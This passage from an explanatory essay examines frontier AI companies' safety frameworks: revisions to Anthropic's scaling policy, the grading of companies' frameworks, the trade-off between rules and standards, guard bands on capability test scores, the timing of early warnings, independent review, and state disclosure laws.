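A safety framework applies the same idea to a whole company, which states in advance what it will treat as dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc. But it says that how to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold is still an open question. Most frameworks therefore describe a danger in words and leave the test, the budget and the numerical cutoff to be decided later.

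Anthropic's 2023 policy prescribed tests, set the share of computing power to spend on elicitation at 1 percent, and required a sixfold buffer below each threshold. The company dropped all three in October 2024. The current version still doesn't name the tests that would determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

Anthropic gives practical reasons for such changes. New research made specific methods outdated. A requirement to assess models every three months led teams to test often instead of improving the tests, so the company extended the interval to six months. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level of safeguards by the time it had models at the current level, because dangerous abilities don't appear in distinct groups.

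The case for revision is strong. OpenAI has had to retire tests its models had outgrown, and Gringras's first sycophancy questions would have precisely measured the wrong thing. A company that could never change its rules would probably make them vague from the start.

The timing of a change can still make it suspect. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard by excluding attacks by sophisticated insiders, then activated the standard for Claude Opus 4 the same month. In July 2026, it clarified its AI research threshold a week before fixing the set of models for its next assessment. Anthropic published a reason for each change, and both reasons may be right. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have made the same changes if its models had been far from the thresholds. It could remove most of this doubt by applying each revision only to models it has not yet begun to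 test, or by publishing the verdict under both the old and new wording.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025 on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which means much of the shortfall isn't due to immature science.

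They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. When a company doesn't publish a list of changes, readers can't easily tell whether a revision strengthened or weakened its commitments. Many frameworks also say that the company "may consider" an important step such as a pause, so it can skip that step without breaking its commitments. The grades involve judgment and measure what companies have written, not how they behave. They also predate the 2026 revisions by Anthropic and Google.

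Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the hardest case, because the company withdrew its promise to keep its own models' risks acceptable whatever its rivals did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organization GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. That is right, since a false promise misleads everyone who relies on it. But a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes hard to keep gives little protection in the situations it was written for. GovAI also fears that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

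### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between a *rule*, whose content is settled beforehand, and a *standard*, which someone has to interpret afterwards. "Keep this food below 5°C" is a rule, and "store food safely" is a standard. An inspector with a thermometer can apply the rule in seconds, and the shopkeeper knows what to expect. But under the rule, the inspector must reject food that was harmless at 6°C and pass food kept at 4°C in a dirty refrigerator. The standard gives the right result in both cases if the inspector is competent and honest.

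*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes UK government guidance that a threshold should be specific enough for several observers with the same information to agree on whether a model has met it. Much of the current wording is not that specific. Pistillo cites the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in OpenAI's first framework, which reasonable readers could interpret differently. He proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of *precursory capabilities*, simpler abilities that a model would need before it could do something dangerous. Companies could then test for the same capabilities and compare their results.

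A rule works best when the measurement is reliable and the situation recurs often. Neither condition holds for the most severe AI risks, which is why Anthropic prefers to make an overall argument that a model is safe. But the company making the argument also wants to release the model, which gives it an incentive to conclude that the model is safe.

A company could combine a fixed rule with judgment by committing to a minimum response at a set score and using judgment only to add precautions. In the invented cyber test, the company would have to restrict the release after three completions, whatever its experts thought, but the experts could also restrict it after two if the attempts looked alarming. This rule would sometimes produce a false positive, for example when a model had seen the answers in training. An outside body, rather than the company, could have the power to waive the response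 in those cases.

### Guard bands and early warnings

A fixed cutoff should also allow for measurement error. Engineers do this with a *guard band*, a margin between the actual limit and the cutoff they use. Suppose a truck may weigh no more than 40 tonnes and the scale has a standard error of 0.3 tonnes. If inspectors accept every reading up to 40, a truck exactly at the limit passes half the time, and a slightly heavier one passes almost as often. To keep an overweight truck's chance of passing below 5 percent, they subtract 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.5 tonnes, from the limit and accept only readings up to 39.5.

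The same calculation works for a capability test. Suppose experts decide that a model becomes dangerous at a true score of 60 percent on a certain kind of question.

| Questions in the test | Standard error | Cutoff with guard band | Dangerous model (true score 60%) passes as safe | Safer model (true score 50%) judged dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, no guard band | 4 points | 60% | 50% | 1% |
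| 150 | 4 points | 53.4% | 5% | 20% |
| 600 | 2 points | 56.7% | 5% | under 0.1% |

The guard band reduces false negatives from 50 to 5 percent, but with 150 questions it also makes one in five of the safer models look dangerous. A test four times as long allows a narrower band and almost eliminates those false positives. Guard bands therefore give developers a reason to measure more precisely, whereas treating a model as safe until a test clearly shows otherwise rewards them for using noisy tests.

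This band covers only chance variation between questions. It doesn't cover progress between tests or poor elicitation, which can hide far more than a few points of ability. Stelling and colleagues want safety margins in frameworks because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly. Anthropic's original sixfold buffer was an attempt at such a margin, but the company abandoned the number because the science of evaluation was not mature enough for it to determine how large the buffer should be. That is a fair objection to the number six, but uncertainty about the right size is normally a reason for a wider margin.

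An early-warning level, such as one of Google's alert thresholds, is the counterpart of a guard band for a quantity that keeps growing. It should depend on how long the response takes. Suppose a developer must have new safeguards ready when a model's time horizon reaches two working months, or about 350 hours, and needs six months to build them. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 3.2 in those six months, so the warning level should be about 110 hours. If progress became twice as fast, the level would have to be about 35 hours, less than one working week. A company that doesn't lower its warning level when progress speeds up will be warned too late.

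### Who judges the result

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who applies the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the company's case depends heavily on arguing that other developers' models are just as risky. When the policy requires outside reviewers, they must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. The company asks them for public comments within 30 days. Those comments can embarrass the company, but its leaders may have already decided by then, and the reviewers cannot block the decision.

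Outside review would be more useful before a test than after it, because a reviewer who has already approved the number of attempts and the cutoff has much less to dispute once the results are in. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies assess whether a test's design can support the claim a developer wants to make, and that they keep some test questions from developers.

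A 2026 proposal would have developers halt when an independent body finds that a model's 50 percent time horizon on METR's tests has passed two months, roughly how long a good researcher without AI needs to write a paper for a leading conference. By contrast, OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement can require a fivefold acceleration that lasts several months, without specifying how many months or exactly how to measure the acceleration. The proposal acknowledges that two months is somewhat arbitrary but argues that a concrete commitment matters more than the exact figure.

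The proposal improves on OpenAI's wording because outsiders could check it, but its plan doesn't specify which point in the uncertainty interval to compare with the cutoff. METR's 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If future intervals were as wide and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a rule based on the upper end would require a halt about 13 months before one based on the lower end. The developer and the judge would have to agree on which point to use before the first close result. They would also need a test with enough tasks that take people months, which would be expensive to build.

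US state laws have begun to make some of this compulsory, mostly by requiring disclosure. *Trust but Verify* explains that California's SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence behind it, so that government bodies can check their claims. The law also requires companies to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The Paypers reports that New York's law will also require companies to publish frameworks, will give them 72 hours to report incidents, and will fine them up to $1 million for a first violation.

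In California, a developer can also be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. These fines could discourage precise commitments, because a promise to restrict a model at three completions out of 30 is much easier to clearly break than a promise to take "appropriate" measures. California still has to decide how detailed a framework must be, and a required minimum, such as the seven entries above, would remove the advantage of being vague.

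The annual audits that Illinois will require go further than disclosure, but their usefulness will depend largely on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its policy, but that review focuses on procedure, not on whether the company's conclusions about risk were correct. If the company had a dated plan, an auditor could check whether it used the number of attempts, the exclusions and the cutoff it had promised. Without one, the auditor can confirm that a meeting took place and that the right people signed the report, but not that the company chose its cutoff before it saw the score.
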